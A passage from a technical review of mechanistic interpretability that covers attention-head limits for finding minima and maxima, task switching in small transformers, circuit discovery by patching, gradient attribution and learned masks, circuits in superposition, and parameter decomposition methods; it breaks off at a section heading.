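To find the minimum, a head can give small numbers much more attention than large ones. Its output is then close to the value vector of the smallest number in the list, however many larger numbers there are. Finding the maximum requires the reverse, and a head with one set of weights can't do both. It might use a jumbled set of weights that favours neither small nor large numbers, but a theorem of Erdős and Szekeres limits how jumbled the weights can be, because any sequence of $M$ different numbers contains a rising or falling subsequence of at least about $\sqrt{M}$ terms.

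Suppose the numbers 1 to 5 have the attention weights 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2. For 2, 4 and 5, the weights fall as the numbers rise, from 5 to 4 to 2. In a list with one 5 and nine 2s, the 5 gets only $2/(2+45)$, or about 4%, of the attention, yet the read-out must still identify it as the maximum. This is possible only if the value vector of 5 points in a direction along which those of 2 and 4 have very small components. In a sequence of $\sqrt{M}$ numbers whose weights fall as the numbers rise, each number's value vector must have its own such direction relative to those of the smaller numbers. If the weights rise instead, the same requirement applies to finding the minimum.

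Vectors that stand out from one another like this are nearly independent. If there are more vectors than dimensions, some must be combinations of earlier ones, and these combinations need large coefficients because the earlier vectors have only small components in the required direction. Hsu and Xu show that each such vector greatly increases the volume of the shape spanned by a selected set of the vectors. Limited length and precision limit that volume, so the number of vectors can't exceed the dimension by much.

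The theorem barely constrains small networks. For ten numbers from a range of 51, as in Urdshals and Urdshals' lists, the right-hand side is 4, while each head has 48 dimensions. The difference becomes large only for very long lists. With 20,001 numbers from a range of 100 million, the right-hand side is 10,000, while Hsu and Xu's construction for the minimum alone uses 148 dimensions and has a left-hand side of only about 680.

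An instruction could also remove the obstacle. The theorem requires both answers from the same output, as in Xu's networks, which compute sums and products on every input. If the input specifies which task to do, an earlier layer can pass that instruction to the position that attends and change its query. Reversing the sign of the query is enough to turn a preference for small numbers into a preference for large ones, so one head could serve both tasks, one at a time. A network is therefore more likely to need separate heads for several tasks when it must answer all of them at once than when it switches between them.

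The theorem also covers only linear read-outs, and an MLP after the head might extract both answers. Hsu and Xu prove a related trade-off for deciding whether a list of $n$ binary digits contains an odd number of ones. An attention layer with $H$ heads and a polynomial read-out of degree $D$ can be built to do this if and only if $D \times H$ is at least $n$. More complex processing after the attention layer can therefore replace some of the heads.

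### When the instruction keeps changing

Li and McClelland's network gets one instruction per list. Gros (2025), in *Small transformer architectures for task switching*, tests whether small networks can follow instructions that change every three to nine symbols. Three control tokens select the task, which is to increase the last number by one, add the last two numbers, or repeat earlier numbers in reverse order. A fourth token modifies or restarts the current task, depending on the task. In an example with arithmetic modulo 10, an instruction to add after "2 3 4 7" gives 1, because $4+7=11$.

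The actual tests used 16 numbers. A standard transformer predicted 45% of symbols correctly when all four instructions occurred, 80% when the only instructions were incrementing and addition, and 84% when they were incrementing and reverse copying. Guessing would give about 6%. A recurrent network and a plain multi-layer perceptron, both older designs, did about as well as the standard transformer.

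This limit applies to very narrow networks more than to transformers in general. Gros's standard transformer had 60 layers but only 20-dimensional vectors and about 240,000 parameters in total. With a different formula for the attention weights, the same design reached 58% on the full test and 99% on incrementing and addition. A larger variant with that formula and separate weights for every position reached about 95% on the full test. Gros doesn't report how the standard transformer did on each instruction alone, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from switching and how much from the tasks themselves.

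### Recurrent networks trained on many cognitive tasks

Neuroscientists have studied switching by instruction in recurrent networks. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) trained single networks on 20 tasks like those used in animal experiments, such as making a decision or remembering a stimulus through a delay. After training, the units had formed clusters. The Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility* (2019) reports that each cluster was active during only some of the tasks, and that the researchers inactivated the clusters one at a time to see what each contributed.

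These recurrent networks look more specialised than Li and McClelland's transformer. Li and McClelland point out that individual units in the recurrent networks were highly selective for tasks, while the transformer's attention heads weren't. Part of this difference may come from comparing components of different sizes. A unit holds one number and a head outputs a whole vector, so a head can contain several selective parts and still matter for every task. A fair comparison would require ablating single neurons or directions in the transformer.

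Tasks can still reuse a specialised cluster if it serves a step that several of them share. Yang and colleagues found that they could get their networks to do certain tasks by combining the instructions for others, which suggests that the networks had learned steps they could recombine. The ring of memory states that Driscoll and colleagues found is one example.

Something similar may happen in brains. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) recorded neural activity in monkeys that switched between three related tasks. The same subspaces of activity (sets of directions across many neurons) represented information relevant to several tasks, and each task engaged them differently. A count of shared neurons alone wouldn't reveal this overlap.

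### Sorting, addition and filtering together

The list tasks that Li and McClelland combined are closely related, so their shared heads are perhaps unsurprising. A stronger test would train one network on sorting, addition and filtering (keeping only the items that meet a condition, such as being even). A limited search found no published network trained on all three. Quirke and colleagues combined only addition and subtraction. Gros's benchmark mixes addition with a list task, but the study compares accuracy and doesn't examine what each component does.

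The single-head sorting circuit suggests looking for a shared copying head in such a network. Sorting and filtering both copy numbers from the list, so they could use the same head, and attention heads that filter lists do occur in language models. The sum of two numbers usually isn't in the list, so the network can't obtain it by copying. If ablating the copying head impaired sorting and filtering but left addition nearly intact, the network would be sharing the head between the tasks that involve copying. If ablation impaired all three, researchers would need to use patching to find out whether the head has one function or several.

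## Separating circuits by ablation, patching and learned masks

Li and McClelland's most accurate list network had only five attention heads, so they could remove each head in turn and test all six tasks. That approach doesn't scale to GPT-2 small, which has more than 32,000 connections between its components, because comparing ten tasks means testing every connection ten times. Researchers have therefore automated the search by patching connections one by one, estimating all the effects together from gradients, or training a mask that keeps a task working with as few parts as possible.

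### Patching one connection at a time

A connection, or edge, carries one component's output to the input of a later component. To test an edge by activation patching, the researcher runs the network on a clean prompt, such as "5+3=", but puts the value from a corrupted prompt, such as "5+4=", on that one edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write the effect as

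$$\left|\,L(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(E = e_{\text{corr}})) - L(x_{\text{clean}})\,\right|$$

Here $L$ scores the output, for example by how much higher the network rates the right answer than the wrong one, and "do" means the experimenter sets the edge's value directly. Averaging over many pairs of prompts gives one number per edge, and the edges whose number exceeds a threshold form the circuit.

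ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) works backwards from the output and leaves an edge patched if patching it hardly changes the result. This helps with backups, where either of two edges is enough for the task. ACDC discards the first edge it tests and must then keep the second, so which one it keeps depends on the order of the tests.

Every test needs another run of the network. ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Syed and colleagues write that the compute it needs grows exponentially, which seems too pessimistic, but ACDC is still slow for a large model. A related method, path patching, confines the patch to one route through the network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) recommends it for studying how components affect one another.

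### Estimating every effect from gradients

Edge attribution patching replaces these separate tests with an estimate. The gradient of $L$ with respect to an edge's value gives the slope of the score, meaning how fast it would change if the value changed slightly. Multiplying the slope by the full change in value predicts the effect of the patch:

$$L(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(E = e_{\text{corr}})) \approx L(x_{\text{clean}}) + (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

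One run on each prompt provides the values, and one backward pass, the operation that computes gradients during training, provides every slope. The researcher then ranks the edges by the size of their predicted effect and keeps the top $k$. The method takes so little compute that Li and Subramani could find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 inputs. They defined a task's circuit as the components that appear in at least a chosen share of those circuits.

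The estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly with the edge's value. Suppose an edge's value $e$ goes from 0 in the clean run to 2 in the corrupted run, and the score changes by $e - e^2/4$. The slope at 0 is 1, so the estimated change is 2, but the real change is 1. If the score changes by $e^2$ instead, the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimated change is zero, but the real change is 4.

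Both errors occur in practice. Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with real patches in a small transformer that completes Python documentation, and found only a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$). The edges with the largest errors had curves like the one in the first example, which flatten as the value moves towards the corrupted one. The zero slope appears when the score is the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched output is from the original. Before any patch, this divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so the slope and the estimate are zero for every edge.

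Hanna and colleagues reduce the first kind of error by averaging the slope over several points between the two inputs. In the example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct change of 1. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses this variant because it approximates real patches more accurately.

The plain estimate recovered known circuits better than ACDC on two of three language tasks, although ACDC uses real patches. One reason may be that a circuit search only has to rank the edges, and a bad estimate can still put an edge in the right half of the list. The comparison is also noisy, because earlier researchers had worked out the "known" circuits by hand, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that those circuits are imperfect. They suggest using the estimate to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest,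 which improved the results on the documentation task.

Gradients can still miss backups, because each estimate concerns a change to one edge alone. A learned mask changes many parts at once.

### Learning which parts to keep

A learned mask has one switch for every component. Gradient descent adjusts the switches while the network's weights stay frozen. Mondorf and colleagues put a switch on each number that an attention or MLP layer adds to the residual stream. The number keeps its normal value $z_i$ if its switch is on and takes its average value $\tilde{z}_i$ if the switch is off.

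Gradient descent can't adjust a switch that is only ever on or off, so the method starts with dimmers. Each component has an adjustable number $s_i$, and the network runs with the mixture

$$\sigma(\beta s_i)\, z_i + (1 - \sigma(\beta s_i))\, \tilde{z}_i ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}(y^{\text{full}}, y^{\text{masked}}) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\beta s_i).$$

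The first term is the cross-entropy between the full network's output probabilities and the masked network's, so it is small when the two agree. The second term adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every component that stays on.

The factor $\beta$ rises during training, often from 1 to 200, which pushes each component's mask value towards 0 or 1. A component with $s_i = 0.05$ has a mask value of 0.51 when $\beta = 1$ and more than 0.9999 when $\beta = 200$, while one with $s_i = -0.05$ ends up close to 0. At the end of training, the components with positive $s_i$ form the circuit.

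The circuit's size depends on the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. Mondorf and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ for copying a string and for writing it twice. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit's output probabilities match the full network's.

| $\lambda$ | Copy: faithfulness | Copy: share kept | Repeat: faithfulness | Repeat: share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 2% | 0.11 | 2% |
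| 0.0001 | 0.94 | 13% | 0.95 | 20% |
| 0.00001 | 0.99 | 16% | 0.98 | 32% |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 30% | 0.99 | 65% |

For the repeating task, raising faithfulness from 0.95 to 0.99 takes more than three times as many components. So the circuit has no natural size, and the overlap between two tasks' circuits always depends on the sparsity penalties used to find them.

### Ten string operations in one network

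Mondorf and colleagues used this method on a transformer with about 58 million parameters, trained on about 83,000 examples of ten string operations and their combinations. Its encoder reads the instruction and the string, and its decoder writes the result. Six operations take one string, and four take two strings separated by a comma.

| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D | A B C D |
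| Echo | A B C D | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | A B C D | D C B A |
| Swap | A B C D | D B C A |
| Shift | A B C D | B C D A |
| Append | A B, C D | A B C D |
| Prepend | A B, C D | C D A B |
| Remove first | A B, C D | C D |
| Remove second | A B, C D | A B |

The network was at least 94% accurate on every operation except prepend (83%) and append (85%). The researchers then trained a mask for each operation on 16,000 examples of it.

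The copy circuit was the smallest. In the decoder, it kept most of the attention that fetches symbols from the encoder and almost nothing else, as one would expect for copying. The prepend circuit was the largest, with 39% of the activations. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that more complex operations use more of the network. But they used a sparsity penalty of 0.00001 for all four two-string operations and 0.0001 for all six one-string operations. Lowering the penalty from 0.0001 to 0.00001 grows the repeat circuit from 20% to 32% of the activations, so at least some of the size difference between the two groups comes from the penalty.

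Most pairs of circuits had an overlap between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, and the larger circuit in each pair contained about 60% of the smaller one. Two random circuits that each kept 20% of the activations would have an overlap of about 0.11. That baseline is too low, though, because the circuits concentrate in certain layers. If both random circuits fell within the same 40% of the activations, their overlap would be 0.33 even if the tasks had no similarity.

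Cross-task performance suggests different relationships among the operations. The repeat circuit copied strings with 90% accuracy and the echo circuit with 83%, but the copy circuit could neither repeat nor echo. Since the copy circuit lies largely inside the others, repeat and echo may use it as a step. Reverse, swap and shift share more components with one another, yet their circuits mostly failed at each other's tasks. The swap circuit, for example, reversed strings with only 27% accuracy, partly because swapping and reversing give the same result for strings of up to three symbols. So each of these three operations also needs components that the others lack.

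### Combining circuits by set union

Because a mask is a list of components, researchers can combine two circuits by keeping every component in either. If the network is modular, the union of two circuits might do something that neither does alone. The table gives accuracies for some of the unions Mondorf and colleagues tested.

| Union | Task | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Union |
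|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| Swap and reverse | Shift | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| Swap and repeat | Reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| Swap and reverse | Reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |
| Swap and repeat | Repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Reverse and echo | Echo | 0% | 93% | 6% |

The 78% is striking, and Mondorf and colleagues take such gains as a sign of some modularity. They suggest that adding the second circuit moves the first one's activations towards a form that suits another task the network has learned. The gain could also come simply from the union's size. The full network can echo with over 99% accuracy, and a union contains more of that network than either circuit does. Two circuits that each keep 20% of the activations and have an overlap of 0.25 together keep 32%. Adding a random set of components of the same size to the repeat circuit would show how much of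 the gain comes from size alone.

The losses are harder to reconcile with modules that fit together. The union of the swap and repeat circuits contains every component of the repeat circuit, but it doesn't repeat any string correctly. The replacement values may be responsible. Components outside the union are set to their averages on the first circuit's task, here swap, so they may still indicate a swap. The result therefore depends on which circuit comes first, unlike a true set union. Using zeros instead removes this dependence, but single-string circuits found that way didn't show the same relations between tasks.

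### Masks over single weights

Five years earlier, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, had trained masks over individual weights. They argue that neurons are like wires, which two computations can share even if the weights that do the computing are separate. Their training also penalises every weight kept, but it switches weights on and off at random, with probabilities that gradient descent adjusts. Each weight starts with a 90% chance of staying on, and the final mask keeps the weights whose probability ends above 50%.

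In one experiment, an MLP adds or multiplies two numbers modulo 100, and an extra input specifies the operation. Both operations use the same input and output units. The researchers trained one mask for each operation. They also inverted each mask to remove exactly the weights it had kept.

| Weights left in the network | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those kept for addition | 100% | 0% |
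| Only those kept for multiplication | 1% | 100% |
| All except those kept for addition | 13% | 69% |
| All except those kept for multiplication | 20% | 17% |

Addition and multiplication use partly separate weights. With addition's weights removed, the network still multiplied with 69% accuracy. With multiplication's weights removed, it could hardly add, but this removed 3.8 times as many weights. Because of that difference in size, the overlap couldn't exceed 0.26 even if every addition weight also served multiplication. Sharing was greatest in the first and last layers, where the operations have the same inputs and outputs. In a recurrent network, removing either operation's weights ruined both operations.

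In the companion experiment, the network performs the same operation twice, computing $a+b$ and $c+d$, but each sum has its own input and output units. The network shared very few weights between the two sums, rather than learning addition once and using it for both. When the researchers removed the weights for the first sum, accuracy on that sum fell to 20%, while accuracy on the second was still 94%.

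Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks share weights because tasks have the same inputs and outputs, and that the similarity of the tasks matters less. They suspect that reuse is hard to learn because a network would have to bring data from different places to the same weights, and the weights that move the data also change it. In the networks of Quirke and colleagues, addition and subtraction share most of their nodes. This could be because the operations are similar or because they read the same digits and write to the same positions. Sharing also varied with network size, and networks too small for their tasks tended to share more.

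The same researchers also trained networks on single types of school mathematics, including sorting and a mixture of addition and subtraction. Masks trained on easy questions lost accuracy on hard ones, which they take as evidence that the networks hadn't learned general rules. But a mask removes whatever its examples don't require, so if the easy sums contain no long carries, the mask can discard the part of a general algorithm that handles them.

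### When skills are spread over the same neurons

If every skill had its own neurons, a researcher could turn a general network into a specialised one by deleting the neurons for all other skills. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this with a task built from parities, which record whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. The input contains task bits, which hold the data, and control bits, each of which selects a subtask with its own group of task bits. When one or more control bits are on, the network must give the parity of all the selected groups together.

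For example, suppose three subtasks have the groups 101, 110 and 100. Their parities are 0, 0 and 1. If all three control bits are on, the groups contain five ones in total, so the answer is 1. The network can get this answer by computing the parity of each group and then the parity of the results. Learning seems to depend on this shortcut. In a version with four groups of four bits, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined task when they also trained on the four simple tasks. None of 40 networks trained on the combined task alone learned it, even after two billion examples.

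For the pruning experiment, the researchers trained networks with two hidden layers on six simple subtasks and two combined tasks. One combines subtasks 0, 1 and 2, and the other combines 3, 4 and 5, so the two have no data in common. The researchers measured how much removing each neuron changed the loss on the first combined task, then deleted neurons in order, starting with the least important.

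Deleting neurons usually reduced accuracy on the wanted task quickly, because most neurons contributed to it. A little further training on that task restored the accuracy. But when the researchers deleted as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the wanted task, this training often brought back some of the unwanted task too, because the remaining neurons still held part of both skills. If each neuron has some weights for one skill and some for the other, deleting whole neurons can't remove one skill and leave the other intact.

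How far the skills were mixed varied from one random start to the next, and in some networks deleting neurons did remove the unwanted skill. Michaud and colleagues could also separate the skills by changing the network. They trained it further on the wanted task with a penalty called the group lasso,

$$\sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2},$$

where each group $g$ contains all the weights $\theta_i$ into and out of one neuron. The square root makes it cheaper to have a few neurons with large weights than many with small ones, so whole neurons shrink to nothing. After this training, the researchers could delete more neurons without harming the wanted task, and further training no longer recovered the unwanted one. But this doesn't tell us how the original network was organised, since the penalty moved the skill into fewer neurons and erased the other.

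Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model, to specialise it in Python code. After moderate further training, deleting random parts worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest gradient-based scores. This is consistent with skills being spread widely across the model, but the further training may also have repaired the damage from deleting the wrong parts. They note that their method of choosing neurons is simple and that a more sophisticated one might separate skills better.

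### Networks with known circuits

These methods are hard to judge on an ordinary network because nobody knows which circuit is the correct one. Researchers therefore also test them on networks built to contain a known circuit. Mondorf and colleagues wrote programs for copy, echo, reverse and swap, and used the Tracr compiler to turn each one into transformer weights. For copy, reverse and swap, their masks recovered every neuron in the compiled circuit. The echo program worked on only 42% of inputs, and its circuit reproduced the program's outputs, including the wrong ones.

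Those networks are tiny, with vectors of 15 to 74 dimensions, and their weights don't resemble trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 transformers that are more realistic. They learned their weights by gradient descent, under a constraint that made each one implement a chosen circuit. ACDC identified the true circuits in these transformers substantially better than subnetwork probing, an earlier mask method, and about as well as edge attribution patching with averaged gradients. So learned masks are not necessarily more accurate, even though they test many components together.

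The constraint works by patching during training. Suppose the chosen circuit computes $a+b+c$ with one head that computes $a+b$ and a later head that adds $c$. The trainer runs the network on 5, 1 and 7, saves the first head's output, and copies it into a run on 2, 3 and 4. If the first head computes $a+b$, the answer should be $6+4=10$, and training penalises any other answer. A second penalty applies when patching a component outside the circuit changes the answer.

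Evan, a participant in the AI safety research programme MATS, extended this method to put several hand-written circuits into one transformer. The four available tasks are to check whether parentheses balance, to check whether there are more left than right parentheses, to delete repeated letters that stand side by side, and to delete any letter that has appeared before. A task token at the start of the input specifies which one to do, and a separate attention head reads it. The circuits share MLP layers, but each has its own attention heads. The training loss is

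$$0.4\,L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{inside}} + 0.4\,L_{\text{outside}},$$

where the terms penalise wrong answers in normal runs, after patches inside the circuits, and after patches outside them.

This provides a known answer for testing circuit-separation methods on a network trained on several tasks. A method should identify the heads as task-specific and the MLP layers as shared. Evan also changed the third term to patch random sets of unused components together instead of one at a time, because two unused heads could otherwise compensate for each other and avoid the penalty.

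The answer key only specifies circuits at the level of whole layers. Evan hoped that the shared MLP layers would contain polysemantic neurons but didn't have time to check. If each task has its own neurons within a layer, the benchmark is too easy to test whether a method can separate skills that are mixed in the way Michaud and colleagues found. A method that works on planted circuits could also fail on natural ones, which aren't constrained to be tidy.

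### Whether the full network uses what the mask finds

A mask shows that part of a network can do a task on its own, but not that the full network does the task that way. A network contains an enormous number of possible subnetworks, and a search among them might assemble a working one that never operated as a unit. As Csordás and colleagues acknowledge, earlier researchers even got networks with random, untrained weights to do tasks merely by choosing which weights to keep.

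The risk is probably smaller for masks over activations than for masks over weights, because they have fewer switches. The transformer of Mondorf and colleagues has about 15,000, while the addition and multiplication network of Csordás and colleagues has more than ten million. Mondorf and colleagues also reduce the risk by rewarding a circuit for matching the full network's output rather than the correct answer, so a circuit that solved the task better would be penalised for every one of the network's mistakes it failed to copy.

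Csordás and colleagues tested the objection by applying a mask to only half of the layers. If the mask had assembled a new algorithm, the masked early layers would produce values that the unmasked later layers couldn't use. In nearly all the networks they tried, accuracy fell only a little. The exception was a very large network for the double-addition task, though a smaller version passed the test. They suspect that the large network computed each sum along several parallel routes, and that the mask cut some of these off halfway.

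They also checked for the opposite error, masks showing separate circuits where the network has one. They edited the double-addition network so that both sums entered and left its hidden layers through identical weights, which forced those layers to process both sums the same way. The masks then showed almost complete sharing. This result also shows that the original network could have used one set of hidden weights for both sums, although training didn't produce that solution.

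Removing the circuit gave a less reassuring result in the double-addition network. When the researchers removed the hidden weights that the mask had kept for one sum, leaving the first and last layers whole, accuracy on that sum was still around 90%. The mask had found one subnetwork that could add, but the remaining weights could add too. A penalty on size encourages this error because, once the mask includes one working route, dropping the others lowers the penalty. Mondorf and colleagues accordingly say that their method doesn't guarantee complete circuits.

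For a network that does several tasks, such duplicates can make shared circuits look separate. If two routes both serve addition and subtraction, the mask for addition may keep one route and the mask for subtraction the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) similarly found that language model circuits for inputs of different frequency had different edges and looked specialised. But the edges found for one group of inputs also worked for the others, and swapping internal values between the groups did no harm. Repeated searches on the same group also returned different circuits, which suggests that several circuits work equally well.

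Mondorf and colleagues' masks seem more stable, since five searches for the prepend circuit returned exactly the same components. But every switch started from the same value, and the random seeds affected only things like the order of the examples. Using zeros instead of averages as the replacement values produced noticeably different circuits for the same operation. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library that combines thirteen search algorithms with six diagnostics and matched baselines, should make it easier to run several searches for the same task before comparing circuits for different tasks.

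## Separating circuits by splitting the weights into parts

A mask can only keep or drop units chosen beforehand, such as heads, activations or single weights. Masking therefore fails to separate two computations that run through the same units, as Michaud and colleagues found when they tried to delete one skill by removing individual neurons. Another approach keeps every neuron and splits the weights into a sum of overlapping parts, ideally one for each computation. The need for this approach depends on how many circuits can share the same neurons.

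### How many circuits fit into one network

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) describes how to compress many small, unrelated networks into one large network. Several neurons in the large network represent each small-network neuron, and each large-network neuron helps represent neurons from many small networks. Averaging over the neurons that represent a small-network neuron recovers roughly the right value, as long as few of the small networks run at once. If each small network has $n$ parameters and $k$ of the $T$ small networks run on any input, the large network needs about $kTn$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors. The number of circuits that fit therefore grows with the number of weights, which is far larger than the number of neurons.

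A note added in August 2025 says that some of the mathematics was wrong. In the original construction, errors grow too quickly from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) repairs this for a plain MLP with $D$ neurons per layer. If each circuit has $d$ neurons per layer and at most $z$ circuits are active on any input, the network can hold about

$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{z^2}\,\frac{D^2}{d^2}$$

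circuits, again up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 neurons per layer, four neurons per circuit and one active circuit, that makes 62,500. Only 250 would fit if each circuit had its own neurons.

Computing with features takes up more room than storing them because a circuit's weights stay in the network even when the circuit is idle. An active circuit leaks a little signal into idle circuits that share its neurons. In the next layer, the idle circuits' weights process this signal and return it to the active circuit as noise. The construction limits this noise by keeping idle circuits silent, with their neurons on the flat part of the ReLU, where small disturbances have no effect. Delegation similarly requires that unselected components don't compute an answer. A network that packs many circuits into few neurons over several layers may therefore benefit from delegation.

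A hand-coded test suggests a much lower capacity in practice. In *Rotations in Superposition*, each circuit has four neurons per layer and rotates a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle in each of six layers if a switch value is 1. In a network with 1,000 neurons per layer, it was hard to fit about 500 such circuits without the errors growing too large. That is twice as many as would fit with separate neurons, but less than 1% of the 62,500 given by the formula. The formula leaves out constant factors and applies to very wide networks, so the test doesn't refute it. Bushnaq says in the post that early decompositions of models like GPT-2 small rarely contain more circuit pieces than a layer has neurons, and he doubts that any real model comes close to the theoretical limit.

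### Writing the weights as a sum

In the corrected construction, the weight matrix of each layer after the first is

$$W = \sum_t E_t\, w_t\, U_t .$$

Here $U_t$ reads circuit $t$'s values from the large network's neurons, $w_t$ is the circuit's small weight matrix, and $E_t$ spreads the result back over those neurons. Each circuit is one term in the sum, even if it shares all its neurons with other circuits. Parameter decomposition tries to recover these terms from $W$ alone.

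Suppose a layer has two inputs and two neurons. Task A always gives it inputs of the form $(x, x)$ and task B inputs of the form $(x, -x)$, with $x$ positive. The trained weights are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer turns task A's inputs into $(2x, 4x)$ and task B's into $(6x, 2x)$. Both neurons respond on both tasks, so ablating either one harms both. A mask over single weights does no better, because removing any of the four changes the result on both tasks. But the matrix is also a sum of two parts:

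$$W = P_A + P_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -3 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$P_A$ turns $(x, x)$ into $(2x, 4x)$ and $(x, -x)$ into zero. $P_B$ turns $(x, -x)$ into $(6x, 2x)$ and $(x, x)$ into zero. During task A, we can remove $P_B$, halve it or leave it alone without changing the result.

We could write $W$ as a sum in infinitely many other ways. For example, we could split it by rows, giving each neuron its own part, but then every input would need both parts. $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the only pair for which each task needs just one part. Both are also simple because they have rank one, meaning that each reads from a single input direction and writes to a single output direction.

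### The first version

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, turned these requirements into a training objective in January 2025. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all the weights of a network as one long vector $\theta^*$ and trains a set of parameter components $P_c$ to minimise three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}} = \mathrm{MSE}\Big(\theta^*, \sum_c P_c\Big)$$

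$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{few}} = D\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),\, f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simple}} = \sum_c s_c(x) \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

The first loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. Braun and colleagues call this requirement faithfulness. It is stricter than circuit faithfulness, because networks with different weights can behave identically.

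For the second loss, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on input $x$. It adds up the $k$ most important components to form the weights $\kappa(x)$, then measures the difference $D$ between the output with these weights and the original output. The third loss penalises complicated components. Here $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of component $c$ in layer $l$, and $s_c(x)$ is 1 for the components in use and 0 for the others. Choosing $p$ between 0 and 1 favours a low rank, meaning few nonzero singular values.

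Braun and colleagues tested the method on networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew, including the toy model that compresses five features into two dimensions. When a single feature is active, only one column of the weight matrix matters, so the right decomposition has one component per column. The method recovered the columns' directions almost exactly, but the components were about 11% too short. In a version with 40 features and 10 dimensions, they were about 6% too short.

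A harder test used an MLP layer of 50 neurons trained to compute $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 separate inputs. Each function used several neurons, which it shared with other functions. The decomposition produced a component for each of the 100 functions, although some components also computed part of a second function. This happened more often when the researchers split the neurons between two layers.

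The method also has practical problems. Every component is as large as the whole network, so a hundred components take a hundred times the memory. The researcher must choose $k$, which requires knowing roughly how many mechanisms each input uses. The gradient estimates are unreliable, for the same reasons as in edge attribution patching.

### Random scaling instead of gradients

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed these problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025) by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces $U_c V_c^\top$, where $V_c$ is the direction a piece reads from and $U_c$ is the direction it writes to. This takes much less memory. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which is necessary if the computations are in superposition.

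Small auxiliary networks replace the gradient estimates and the choice of $k$. For each piece they predict an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1-g_c(x))\,r_c ,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can end up anywhere between absent and fully present. The loss combines four terms:

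- the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces
- the difference in output when all the matrices use randomly scaled pieces
- the same difference when only one matrix does
- the importance penalty $\sum_c |g_c(x)|^p$, which pushes as many pieces as possible towards 0

The random scaling rules out decompositions that only look sparse. Suppose a decomposition of the two-neuron layer contained $P_B$, two copies of $P_A$ (one for small $x$ and one for large $x$) and a piece $-P_A$ to make the sum correct. Each input would still need only one piece, which would wrongly suggest that the network handles small and large numbers separately. If the second copy stays on while the first is in use, task A's result doubles to $(4x, 8x)$. Random scaling often leaves the second copy partly on, so training penalises this split.

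The table compares the two versions on the feature-compression models. A cosine of 1 means the recovered directions are exactly right, and a length ratio of 1 means the sizes are too.

| Model | Attribution-based: cosine | Length ratio | Stochastic: cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

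The stochastic version also worked on a model with 102 functions and 51 neurons across three layers, whereas the attribution-based version had worked poorly on more than two layers. Each piece the stochastic version finds belongs to a single weight matrix, so someone still has to group the pieces into full mechanisms. The right groups were easy to see in the toy models.

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) ran the test closest to an algorithmic task. They trained a transformer with two attention layers, each with one head, to find an earlier marker token and output the token that had followed it. This task requires the two-step circuit that continues repeated text. The decomposition had eleven pieces in the second head's value matrix, probably because that matrix has to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens. The other query, key and value matrices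 had one piece each.

These pieces reproduced the network's output almost perfectly, but the attention pattern in the first layer differed noticeably from the original, with a KL divergence of 0.385 compared with 0.002 in the second layer. Christensen and Smith scored only the last token, so the decomposition may have dropped attention at positions that didn't affect that token.

### Adversarial scaling and a whole language model

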